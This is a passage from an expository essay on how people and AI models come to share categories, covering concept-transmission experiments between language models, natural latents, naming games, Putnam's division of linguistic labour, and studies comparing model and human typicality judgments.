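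Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that any set of examples fits endlessly many rules, but argue that the two models consider the same restricted set of candidates. One of their checks suggests that this shared set can matter far more than the labels. They replaced the labels with those of an unrelated mechanical rule, such as whether the text contains a question mark, and asked the second model to pick the rule from four descriptions. Llama-3.1-8B still picked the original concept 45% of the time, compared with 47% when the labels were genuine. When they added the mechanical rule as a fifth option, the model picked it only 5% of the time. They therefore don't use multiple choice to measure how well the second model recovers the concept. In their main test, the second model's rule has to predict labels on new texts, and the mechanical labels scored much lower than the genuine ones.

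Even so, the second model usually recovered little. Across 449 of the concepts, it recovered an average of 0.036 bits with Qwen2.5-14B in both roles and 0.043 bits with Llama-70B. For comparison, two judges who each say yes to half of the texts and agree on 62% of them share about 0.042 bits.

Adding four labelled texts, two yes and two no, to the first model's definition raised recovery by only 0.005 bits with Qwen2.5-14B and 0.007 with Llama-70B, although the researchers had expected examples to convey what a definition can't. With a gain of this size, the two imaginary judges would agree on about 63% of texts instead of 62%. Forty-two concepts appeared to benefit more with one model and 43 with the other, but only four were on both lists, about as many as chance would produce. Part of the small gain came from preventing a trivial failure, answering no to every new text, which Llama-70B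 did for 121 of the 449 concepts when given only the definition and for 92 when also given the examples.

The design is biased towards rules that can be put into words, because the second model has to write a rule and anything the examples convey that it can't express is lost. To check this, Spangher and colleagues let the second model pass on labelled texts instead of a rule. Four texts recovered less than the rule did, at 0.022 bits against 0.036 with Qwen2.5-14B and 0.030 against 0.043 with Llama-70B. Passing on all 30 still did not beat the rule.

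That answers part of the objection, but the bias starts earlier. Every concept in the study came with a written definition, typically under 20 words long, and a model produced the labels to be recovered by interpreting that definition. The study therefore could not include a concept that people can recognise but have never managed to define. The measure also rewards any rule that the second model can restate, even if the first model misunderstood the concept.

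### Concepts on which the models' agreement levels off

Spangher and colleagues also sorted the concepts by whether more capable models do better on them. They had 14 open models, with 1.2 to 73 billion parameters, label texts by the same definitions, and measured how closely each model agreed with the consensus of the others. They then compared the trend with agreement on mechanical rules, such as whether a text contains a digit. Because the models used the definitions and not the recovered rules, the results show how far models that share a definition agree on cases.

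| How agreement changes with capability | Concepts | Typical content | Agreement among the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off at or near the standard of the mechanical rules | 321 | Local devices, such as a setup and punchline | 0.75 |
| Still rising | 884 | Structure of a whole text, such as a consistent fictional world | 0.68 |
| Levels off below that standard | 65 | Identities and social groups, such as a comic persona | 0.52 |

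The researchers describe the first group as concepts that models can already transmit and the second as concepts that future models may transmit, though the second description is an extrapolation. The boundary between the two groups is also unstable. Without the most capable model on each curve, the first group shrinks to 224 concepts and the second grows to 971, while the third hardly changes, at 62.

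Which concepts fall in the third group depends on where the researchers set the standard. It ranges from 0.36 for patents to 0.79 for humour because models agree less about mechanical rules in some fields than in others. The four fields with no concepts in the third group have the lowest standards. A concept on which agreement levels off at 0.5 would fail in humour but pass in patents.

A more capable model, GPT-5.6, did not exceed the standard on any of the 65 concepts. But it exceeded the standard on only one of 65 comparison concepts from the other groups, and its typical agreement with the consensus was 0.31 for both sets. It was also more accurate than any of the 14 models on the mechanical rules. A model whose reading of a definition is better than the consensus reading will disagree with the consensus, so this test can't show whether the concepts are too hard for GPT-5.6.

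Many of the 65 concepts may have levelled off because the texts were unsuitable. Of the 65, 41 concern humour, and the models had judged them on short Reddit jokes, where a persona sustained over a body of work can't appear. Spangher and colleagues repeated the recovery test with longer published humour pieces. With Qwen2.5-14B, 15 of the 17 concepts they could compare improved, by an average of 0.066 bits, while the comparison concepts did not improve. Concepts that depend on an audience, such as whether a joke will spread online, did not change.

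People apparently agree on many of the concepts that cause models trouble. A language-model agent searched for published measurements of human agreement and found them for 37 of the 65. Agreement was high for 8 of these (0.80 or more on kappa or a similar scale), moderate for 20 (0.40 to 0.79) and low for 9, so it was at least moderate for 76%. For instance, trained annotators reached a kappa of 0.72 on whom a dark-humour meme targets, but kappa was 0.19 for the originality of a joke's premise. The search also found measurements for 679 concepts in the other two groups, and human agreement was low for 53% of them.

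The comparison is too loose to show that people share something that models lack. The high figures come almost entirely from trained coders with a detailed codebook, whereas the models had a sentence or so. Some of the studies also measured something else. For example, "concrete imagery" in comedy counts as a concept with high human agreement because averaged ratings of the concreteness of single words correlate at 0.92 with older ratings. The results do show that people can agree on a concept even when these models disagree on it.

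### Consciousness defined by example

Philosophers sometimes define a concept by examples because they don't agree on any description of it. Eric Schwitzgebel does this for consciousness in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* (2016). His positive examples include sensory experiences, mental images, vivid emotions and dreams. His negative examples include the release of growth hormone, knowledge a person has but isn't thinking about, and the brain's reactions to images the person doesn't notice. He defines consciousness as the most obvious feature that the positive examples have and the negative examples lack.

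People who accept all these examples can still disagree about whether a machine could be conscious. Every example, positive or negative, comes from a creature with a living brain, so the examples fit both a rule that requires a living brain and a rule that doesn't. In the ten-feature case, the teacher showed that features 3 to 10 were unnecessary by presenting a member that lacked them. Here the teacher would have to present a conscious machine, which is the case in dispute. More negative examples wouldn't help, since they could only show that a living brain is not enough.

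Even if the most obvious feature the examples share is the experience itself, and nobody thinks of neurons when recalling a dream, we can't infer from this whether experience can occur without neurons. Schwitzgebel intends to leave such questions open. He requires the definition to let us still wonder about unclear cases, such as simple animals. In *AI and Consciousness* (2025) he argues that we will soon build systems that are conscious according to some mainstream theories but not others, and that we won't know which theories are right.

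Keith Frankish, who thinks that consciousness as many philosophers conceive of it is an illusion, replied that he could accept Schwitzgebel's definition. He thinks it is too neutral to decide between him and his opponents, because it doesn't say what kind of feature the examples share. David Papineau had earlier argued that our concepts of experience may not determine whether they refer to physical states of the brain or to the roles those states play, since in people the two always occur together. If he is right, there may be no fact about whether a silicon copy of a person feels anything, and people who wanted a verdict would have to decide whether to extend the word "conscious" to the copy.

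## What makes separate agents arrive at the same categories

Separate communities often have similar categories that they didn't learn from each other, though they could easily disagree about some cases, such as whether a silicon copy of a person is conscious. *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations* (Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola, 2021) mentions plants, geometric shapes, emotions, colours and kinship as examples of similar categories. The similarities could arise because the things people sort already fall into groups, because people adjust their categories when they talk to each other, or because they leave the sorting to the same experts.

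### Clusters in the world

W. V. Quine thought that learners start out with a sense of similarity. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*, he says that an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without such a sense, nobody could form a habit, because every new thing would seem equally similar to everything before it. In another passage, reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine suggests that natural selection produced this sense, to the extent that it fits regularities in nature and leads to successful predictions. People revise it as they grow up, and science eventually supplies standards of similarity based on theory.

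Common ancestry could therefore give people similar dimensions and attention weights, but they would still need to put the boundary in the same place. Yudkowsky argues in *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* that the world often makes this easy. He imagines a space with a dimension for every property a thing can have. Robins, sparrows and pigeons lie close together, with eagles and falcons nearby and penguins and ostriches further out. In his view, people notice the cluster first and form the category "bird" to match it.

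On this account, a definition is meant to lead the listener to the right cluster. "Feathered flying things" does this for birds even though penguins don't fly, and Yudkowsky thinks it is nitpicking to object to a definition that works well enough. Like Wittgenstein's games, the cluster may have no defining features. Two people can use definitions that cover different things and still arrive at the same category. "Animals with beaks that lay eggs" would also lead most listeners to birds, although it fits turtles as well. Readers of the essay pointed out that mathematics is an exception.

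Clusters help people agree on categories because few things lie in the gaps between clusters. Suppose two people sort things along a line from 0 to 1, and one puts the boundary at 0.45 and the other at 0.55. If the things are spread evenly along the line, the two people disagree about 10% of them. If the things form two equal bell-curve clusters, centered at 0.25 and 0.75, each with a standard deviation of 0.08, they disagree about only 0.6%.

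In *Is Semantics Possible?* (1970), the philosopher Hilary Putnam describes natural kinds as classes whose usual features are held together by deep-lying mechanisms. The chemical elements are the standard example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*. Every gold atom has 79 protons and every platinum atom has 78, and no atom can have a number in between. Chemists in different countries who sort pure samples will therefore find the same gap between the two metals.

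Species have less clear boundaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they evolve, which makes it hard to say when a new species has replaced an older one. Living birds form a distinct cluster partly because the intermediate forms between them and other reptiles have died out, but someone sorting fossils has to draw a line through those forms. Human heights also vary without a gap, so people who agree on everyone's height can still disagree about who is tall.

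People may also sort the same things differently because they have different purposes. *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language* (Steels and Belpaeme, 2005) gives the example of mushrooms that differ only in colour. If the edible ones are orange and the others white, one word for orange is enough. If both are orange but in slightly different shades, people who eat mushrooms need a finer distinction than people who only photograph them.

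### Natural latents

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is roughly that many different minds in the same environment will come to use the same high-level concepts (AXRP podcast interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, 2022). *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have done nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word. The paper also proves conditions under which an agent can be sure of translating a concept into another agent's terms.

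Alice and Bob, who could be a person and a machine, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, which is something the agent infers instead of observing directly. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knew the value of Bob's variable could work out the value of hers, whatever variable Bob uses. She can be sure of this if and only if her variable, Λ, meets two conditions:

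mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that once Alice knows her variable Λ, learning about one part gives her no further information about the other. Redundancy means that she could work out Λ from either part alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Bob's variable also has to meet the mediation condition.

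Someone can estimate the temperature of a gas in a closed container very precisely from any one region of the gas. Once they know the temperature, the exact state of the molecules in that region gives them almost no further information about the molecules in a distant region.

Since the two regions are independent given Bob's variable, that variable must contain any information they share. Both regions carry the temperature, so Bob's variable must contain it, even if he has never thought of it as a separate quantity. Conversely, Bob could use the complete state of either region as his variable, because either one meets the mediation condition. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in both cases, each region must determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

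The result also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine that Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. She starts out thinking that every bias is equally likely. Her two answers nearly always match, and the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about her answer for the first. (A fair coin flip has 1 bit of uncertainty.) The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the coin's exact bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about whether Carol called it a "heads" coin. Most of the uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins, which are the borderline cases. If each batch were a single flip, one batch would leave 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the other, so the theorem would guarantee almost nothing.

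Natural latents do not always exist. Suppose two film critics each like half of all films and agree about 80% of them. Any quantity you could work out with certainty from either critic's verdict alone would have to be the same for every film, because every combination of verdicts sometimes occurs. But a constant can't explain why the critics usually agree. One filmgoer might explain the agreement by the quality of the acting and another by the size of the budget, and neither could necessarily translate the other's explanation.

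The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions and divide the world into the same two parts, which is a strong assumption for agents with different experience. Even then, it guarantees that they share a quantity, but not that they divide it into categories at the same point. Two people can both know that a bath is at 31°C and disagree about whether it is warm. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. They expect, plausibly but without proof, that systems with limited capacity will settle on natural latents, because a natural latent is the least information that fully accounts for the relationship between the two parts.

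### Two words and a space to divide

People who talk about a continuous quantity may still settle on a boundary between categories. Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel (2009), in *Voronoi Languages*, analyse a game in which a speaker sees a point in a similarity space and says one of a few words, and a hearer guesses the point. Both players lose more the further the guess is from the point. If the loss is the squared distance, the hearer's best guess for a word is the average of the points for which the speaker uses it. The speaker's best choice is the word that leads the hearer to guess closest to the point.

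This is the nearest-prototype rule again, but here it follows from two people trying to understand each other with too few words, so we don't need to assume that people think in prototypes.

Suppose the points lie evenly on a line from 0 to 1, and there are two words. If the boundary is at K, the average point below it is K/2 and the average point above it is (1 + K)/2. The boundary has to be halfway between these two guesses, so

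K = ½ × [K/2 + (1 + K)/2] = ¼ + K/2

which gives K = 0.5. The two prototypes are at 0.25 and 0.75.

The players can reach the boundary at 0.5 without algebra. If they start with the boundary at 0.7, the hearer's best guesses are 0.35 and 0.85, so the speaker does best to move the boundary to 0.6. The hearer then adjusts the guesses, and the boundary moves to 0.55, then 0.525. Each round halves the distance to 0.5, so two communities that never meet will end up with the same boundary wherever they start.

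But the agents have to encounter similar cases. If points become steadily more common from 0 to 1, so that the density at x is 2x, the same reasoning gives K² + K − 1 = 0, and the boundary is at about 0.618. Members of this community would disagree with members of the community whose boundary is at 0.5 about every point between the two boundaries, even though both communities have found the best way to use two words.

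When cases vary along two dimensions, agents that see identical cases may still form different categories. Jäger and colleagues show that two words can divide a square with either a vertical or a horizontal line, with the same average loss of 5/48, or about 0.104. A diagonal split would have a slightly higher average loss of 1/9, or about 0.111, and small changes in usage would lead players away from it.

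In the square of cups and bowls, for example, one community could use its two words for narrow and wide vessels, and another could use them for drinking and eating vessels. Neither could improve on its language, but they would disagree about half of the vessels, as Ana and Ben would if she looked only at use and he looked only at shape.

A community can also get stuck with a worse convention. The best convention for a rectangle cuts the longer sides in half. Cutting the shorter sides in half is also stable, as long as the longer sides are less than about 1.22 times the length of the shorter ones. Small changes to the boundary or the guesses would only make communication worse, so the players have no reason to move towards the better convention.

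### Colour categories in artificial agents

Jäger and colleagues' players all measure distance in the same way. Steels and Belpaeme likewise gave their simulated agents identical colour vision. They tested whether agents with the same vision, way of learning and surroundings needed to communicate to form the same categories. Each population typically had ten agents. An agent looked at four colour chips, drawn at random from a set of 1,269, and had to find a category that fitted a particular one of them but not the other three. If it failed, it added a category or adjusted one. After 1,000 rounds, the agents succeeded nearly every time, but their categories differed from one another's.

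In another version, one agent (the speaker) named a colour chip and another (the hearer) had to pick it out. If the hearer chose wrongly, the speaker pointed to the right chip and the hearer adjusted its categories and vocabulary. Successful exchanges strengthened the word and its category. In a third version, agents inherited their categories, and those that told colours apart best produced copies of themselves with random changes.

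Steels and Belpaeme measured how far apart two agents' sets of categories were, with 0 for identical sets. They ran each version with five separate populations.

| How agents got their categories | Distance within a population | Distance between populations |
|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | 9.2 to 9.8 | 10.1 to 11.3 |
| Learning while naming colours | 0.30 to 0.55 | 3.8 to 6.1 |
| Inheriting them | 0.05 to 0.40 | 3.7 to 6.3 |

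Agents that talked to each other ended up with almost the same categories, but the categories differed between populations. The same happened when agents inherited their categories. This suggests that natural selection, which Quine credited with our sense of similarity, could explain why people agree with each other without explaining why they would agree with an agent that had a separate history. The comparison is loose, because these agents inherited whole categories and not just a sense of similarity.

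The colour chips had no clusters for the agents to find, which made it harder to converge by learning alone. Steels and Belpaeme therefore also used a clustering program to extract 11 colour categories per agent from photographs of nature or of cities. These categories varied about half as much between agents as those extracted from evenly distributed colours, so structure in the data helped the agents converge but didn't replace communication.

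In *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, Jameson objected that the simulations leave out much of the variation in how people perceive colour. People whose eyes differ would presumably find it harder to converge on the same categories by learning alone, so the objection may strengthen the case for communication. In *Language and the game of life*, Harnad (2005) objected that colour categories are unrepresentative and that language is more than naming. In his view, language evolved because it let people acquire categories by instruction instead of trial and error. The naming game leaves this out, since its agents can't explain a category to each other.

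### Why large groups converge

Guilbeault and colleagues tested communication in an experiment with 1,480 Americans whose first language was English. Participants were assigned at random to 80 pairs or to groups of 6, 8, 24 or 50, with 15 groups of each size. They named unfamiliar shapes from a continuous range of 1,500. In each round, players were paired at random. One partner typed a label of up to six characters for one of three shapes, and the other had to pick out that shape. Both earned 10 cents if they succeeded and lost 1 cent if they failed. Everyone played at least 100 rounds.

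The researchers took the labels that caught on in each group and divided the number that two groups shared by the number that either group used. This overlap averaged 6% for pairs, 35% for groups of 24 and 50% for groups of 50. Pairs also differed from one another in where they divided the range of shapes, whereas the 15 groups of 50 showed no significant differences. With so few groups, the lack of a significant difference is weaker evidence of agreement than the shared labels.

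Larger groups were more like one another than smaller groups were, even though their members came up with a greater variety of labels. Guilbeault and colleagues attribute this to critical mass. Only a few labels, such as "crab" and "bunny", occurred to many people independently. In their model, a label tends to spread once about a quarter of the group has come up with it.

Suppose 40% of people would think of "crab" for a certain shape, 5% would think of "sumo", and a label reaches critical mass when at least a quarter of a group thinks of it. In a pair, one person is enough, so "crab" reaches critical mass 64% of the time and "sumo" about 10% of the time. Any other label as rare as "sumo" has the same chance, so different pairs often adopt different labels. In a group of 50, at least 13 people have to think of a label, so "crab" reaches critical mass about 99% of the time and "sumo" in less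 than one in a million groups.

To test whether "crab" had won only because it described the shape best, Guilbeault and colleagues ran six more groups of 24 in which 37% of the players were working for the researchers and used "sumo" where earlier groups had used "crab". "Sumo" beat "crab" in all six groups, and similarity between groups rose to 58%. This suggests that a label's popularity can outweigh the advantage of a more obvious one.

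This also suggests why the groups of 50 converged when the populations of artificial agents did not. The people all spoke English and lived in the same country, so the same labels tended to occur to them. The artificial agents made up words from random syllables, so no word was more likely than another to occur to many of them. A large group makes a shared tendency more reliable but doesn't create one. Fifty people who were equally inclined to divide a square vertically or horizontally could still settle on either division, and fifty people from a different culture might have settled on a label other than "crab".

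The game also did not require players to agree on exact boundaries. The three shapes were always at least 75 steps apart on the range of 1,500, so players never had to tell very similar shapes apart. In ordinary conversation, people may have even less reason to align their boundaries. Lupyan, Piantadosi and colleagues, in *How Much Do We Agree on What Words Mean?*, consider three explanations for how people communicate despite attaching different meanings to everyday words. The differences may rarely matter, people may quickly repair misunderstandings or infer what a speaker meant, or serious misunderstandings may be more common than people acknowledge. In all three cases, people can keep talking without changing their categories, whereas the players in both naming games learned of every mistake immediately.

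### Leaving the decision to experts

People can also share a category that most of them can't apply. Many people know that elms and beeches are trees but can't tell them apart. Putnam used the word *stereotype* for the conventional idea of what a kind of thing is like, which is close to a prototype. In an example discussed in the podcast episode *Hilary Putnam on Linguistic Meaning (Part Two)*, someone who knows little about trees has the same stereotype for "elm" and "beech", and might define both as "a large tree that loses its leaves". Yet the two words refer to different trees even when that person uses them, so calling a row of beeches elms is a mistake.

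Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and reference*, attributes shared categories to a division of linguistic labour. Every community has words for things that only some speakers know how to recognise. Everyone else can use those words because they can rely on the speakers who know.

The experts do not simply decide what the word refers to. In a passage reprinted in *The Pragmatism Reader*, Putnam imagines pointing to a glass and saying that this liquid is called water, which assumes that it is the same liquid as most of what other speakers have called "water". If the glass contains gin, the assumption is false and the definition fails. Putnam holds that "water" applied to the same liquid in 1750 as in 1950, although nobody in 1750 knew its chemical composition. So even the best experts of a period can be wrong about what falls under a word. This would also explain how two sailors can agree that whales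 are fish and both be wrong.

An agent who defers to an expert needs only to know whom to ask, not how to apply a definition or a prototype. Two people with different definitions and stereotypes of an elm will agree about every tree in a park if they ask the same botanist. Deference can therefore give people the same extension without making their unaided verdicts any more alike. People who can only guess which trees are elms will have a kappa of about 0 when they judge alone, even if they share a definition and a stereotype.

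Deferring to experts works best for words such as "elm" and "water", where experts have something to discover. In his 1970 paper, Putnam treats "bachelor" differently because it has an explicit definition that ordinary speakers know. Deference also requires experts who agree, so the biologists who contradicted themselves about what counts as behaviour would give little help to people who relied on them. If two people consult different experts, their verdicts will match only as often as the experts' do. For example, someone who follows the New York tax department, which counts a burrito as a sandwich, will disagree with someone who follows the Massachusetts judge who ruled that it isn't one.

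## Whether machines place typical cases and boundaries where people do

Someone who asks a language model whether a burrito is a sandwich is treating it as an expert on the boundaries of the category. Language models learn words largely from people's writing, so they may have learned people's typical cases and boundaries too. Researchers test this by comparing a model's similarity space with people's, and then comparing how the model and people sort items into categories and which items they treat as typical.

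### Comparing two similarity spaces

A language model turns each word or text into a vector, a long list of numbers that gives its position in a similarity space. Researchers with access to these vectors can calculate the distance between any two. Otherwise, they can ask the model questions they would ask a person, such as which of three things is the odd one out.

Zhu, Duan and Li (2026), in *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, use representational similarity analysis, a standard way to compare two spaces. It lists the distance between every pair of items in each space, then calculates the rank correlation between the two lists.

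Two agents can score highly on such a test and still draw different boundaries. Ana and Ben, who sorted cups and bowls, gave shape and use different weights. For pairs of vessels picked at random, the ordinary correlation between Ana's distances and Ben's is

(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) / √((0.5² + 0.5²) × (0.8² + 0.2²)) ≈ 0.86

yet they disagree about 18.75% of vessels. Now suppose Ben adopts Ana's weights but thinks of the typical cup as slightly wider and more often used for food, at (1, 1) instead of (0, 0). The distances between vessels are now the same for both of them, so the correlation is 1. But Ben's boundary is x + y = 5 and Ana's is x + y = 4, and they disagree about 22% of vessels.

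A correlation over all pairs can also be high even if a few items are badly misplaced. With 100 items there are 4,950 pairs, and each item appears in only 99 of them. Zhu and colleagues therefore also calculate a margin for each text, which is its distance from the nearest other category's prototype minus its distance from its own category's prototype. If the margin is negative, the nearest-prototype rule would put the text in the wrong category.

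### Categories and typicality in language models

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with people on 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from two studies by Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg. The models had 300 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers needed the models' vectors, so they could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

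To compare categories, they clustered each model's vectors into as many groups as there were human categories. They measured the match by adjusted mutual information, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect match. The score averaged about 0.45 for the vectors at the models' input and about 0.55 for the best internal layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and did at least as well as models 100 times its size.

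In one study, researchers measured how close each item's vector was to the vector for its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models of the kind that power chatbots. A typical person's ratings would match other people's much more closely. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.4, within the range Barsalou found, one person's ratings should correlate with a large group's average at about √0.4, or 0.63.

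Shani and colleagues conclude that the models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss their internal structure. The evidence about boundaries is weak, because a model can separate furniture from birds without classifying borderline items such as bookends the way people do. The conclusion about internal structure assumes that a model represents typicality by the distance between two word vectors. A model whose vector distances don't match human typicality judgments might still rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin when asked.

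*Hey, guess what* (2026) compared people's judgments of whether events were typical with those of models asked directly, and found moderate agreement at best. Of 28 combinations of model and prompt, only GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning had a kappa above 0.4 both for events meant to be typical (0.43) and for events meant to be atypical (0.51).

Models may also draw sharper boundaries than people do. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025, updated 2026) compares 72 Americans with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Both were asked to imagine situations that evoke one of 15 emotions and rate them on 17 scales, such as how pleasant the situation was and how much effort it took. The models arranged the emotions broadly as people did, but they rated instances of the same emotion more alike and different emotions further apart. Giving the models demographic personas changed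 their ratings but did not remove this pattern.

Some of the extra spread in the human data may have come from the study's design. An average of about four people rated each situation, and different people rated different situations, whereas each model rated all 270.

### One word from 105 models

Asking an agent for an example is another way to find out what it considers typical. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to name a member of each of 95 categories, such as trees, and also to pick any word they liked. Each model was supposed to give eight one-word answers to every prompt. In the answers, which date from July to early October 2026, 95% of the trees named were oaks.

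Parikh compared the models' answers with older data in which American undergraduates listed members of the same categories. Oak was the first answer for 31% of these students. Across the 20 categories in both sources, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers.

The students listed as many members of each category as they could, while the models had to give a single word. The 69% figure also pools repeated answers from each model, whereas each student counts once. In the 14 categories with full human data, the gap remained when Parikh gave each model one vote. The top answer got 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students'. The students were also a narrow group, from around 2004, and a broader sample would probably have given even more varied answers.

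Models could vary less than people and still share their idea of what is typical. An agent that always gave people's most common answer would never vary, but its answer would be as typical as possible. That explains only part of the result, because the models' top answer matched the students' in only 5 of the 14 categories. When asked for a fruit, 14% of students named an orange first, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were "orange". Some mismatches don't show a different idea of what is typical. Two thirds of the students named their own country, the United States, and a model has no country of its own.

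Much of the uniformity seems to appear when developers train a model on example responses. In the open model OLMo 3.1 32B, this stage raised the share of answers that matched the 105 models' most common answer from 23% to 54%. Before this stage, the model already ranked that answer first among the leading candidates in 68% of categories, so the training mostly made it more likely to give an answer it already ranked first.

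In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), making Mistral's and Llama's choices more random made their word associations more varied but less typical of people's. People gave an average of 38.4 different associations to a word, while Mistral gave 14.5, Llama 6.8 and Qwen 1.4. With more randomness, Mistral's average rose to 33.8 and Llama's to 27.5.

Like the examples that people volunteer, these answers reveal little about where a boundary is.

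### When models agree with each other but not with people

If a hundred models all say that a hot dog is a sandwich, they may have learned people's concept, or they may share a bias from similar training. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by comparing models with several people instead of one. Five models, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, scored 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and daily life in eight Indian languages, and three people also scored each answer.

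The first three columns of figures are the average correlations they found. The last is a calculation from those figures.

| Criterion | Two people | Two models | A model and a person | Two models, if they shared only people's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.12 |
| Made-up content | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.16 |
| Task quality, which raters can check | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.37 |

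If people agree because they share one standard, and models agree with each other only as far as they have learned it, the correlation between two models should be the square of the model-person correlation divided by the correlation between two people. For linguistic acceptability, that is 0.207² / 0.357 = 0.12. The actual correlation was three times as high, so if people do share one standard, about two thirds of it came from something the models shared with each other but not with people. For task quality, the fraction was about 30%.

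Averaging the scores of more models does not solve the problem, because it removes only what is peculiar to each model. On linguistic acceptability, the average of an unlimited number of similar models would correlate with one person's scores at 0.207 / √0.356, or about 0.35, which is no better than a second person's scores do.

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports a similar pattern when models and readers select sentences from a document. After accounting for overlap due to sentence position and length, the selections of a typical pair of models still overlapped 2.3 times as much as those of two readers.

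Agreement among models is weak evidence about people unless someone has compared the models with people on the same kind of question. It is better evidence when the answer can be checked, presumably because people and models are then responding to the same facts.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

Perhaps models agree because they are all learning about the same world. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve, even if some learn from images and others from text. If people's concepts also reflect that reality, better models should come to share those concepts too.

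*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes the original test, which used 1,024 captioned images. For each image, the researchers found the ten most similar images according to a vision model, and the ten captions most similar to the image's own caption according to a language model. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to those images. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

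When Koepke and colleagues repeated this with one pair of models, the overlap was 13.5%, compared with about 1% by chance. But in a collection of only 1,024 images, the ten nearest to a given image are often not very similar to it. When they searched 15 million images instead, the overlap fell to 0.8%. In the larger collection, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Overlap between two vision models or two language models stayed stable as the collection grew, so a larger collection does not always lower the overlap. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organise the things within them differently.

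Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some measures of similarity give higher scores to models with longer vectors, even if the models have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which raises the scores of models with more layers. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Models still tended to agree on which items were near each other, but not on the distances between them.

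Two agents can agree on each item's nearest neighbours and still put category boundaries in different places. Suppose one agent places items numbered 1 to 100 at those positions on a line, and another places each item at the square of its number. Every item has the same two nearest neighbours for both agents. If both take items 1 and 100 as the prototypes of two categories and assign every other item to the nearer prototype, the first agent puts the boundary between items 50 and 51, and the second puts it between items 70 and 71. They disagree about 20 of the 100 items.

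Other researchers are more favourable to the hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. Part of the dispute is about what counts as convergence. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the hypothesis is that models agree fully, while the evidence for it is overlapping neighbours, a much weaker criterion.

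Models may also resemble each other because developers build them in similar ways. According to *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models with random weights scored 0.864 for similarity to each other, while trained ones scored 0.612. This shows that models can score high without any knowledge of the world. It doesn't prove that training makes models less similar, because the measure is one of those that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated.

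How similar two systems are internally is also an imperfect guide to how similarly they behave. Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which networks behaved alike although their representations did not match. Finding out whether two agents agree on cases requires comparing their judgements of those cases.

### Training models on human similarity judgments

Developers can train models towards human judgments of similarity instead of waiting for the two to converge. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) did this with vision models in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They first adjusted one model to predict which of three images people would pick as the odd one out. It predicted 61.7% of choices correctly, and the best possible score was 66.7% because people disagreed with one another. They then used this model to judge a much larger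 set of images and trained other models to reproduce its judgments.

They tested the results on new odd-one-out questions of three kinds. Guessing would give 33%.

| What the question tests | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing very different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Telling categories apart | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

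Models could score above the human figure because the correct answer was the majority's choice, and individual people often depart from the majority.

Before this training, the image classifier ViT-B scored barely above chance when comparing very different things, but classifiers like it scored at least 82% at telling categories apart. ViT-B treated lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their colour, texture or background. So a model can separate categories much as people do while judging similarity very differently, which is the reverse of Ana and Ben's problem.

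The training also helped with other tasks. When models had to learn categories from one labelled image per category, results improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy on a set of photographs that models often misclassify rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that also accepts images, scored well below the retrained models on the odd-one-out questions, so the method was still useful at the time.

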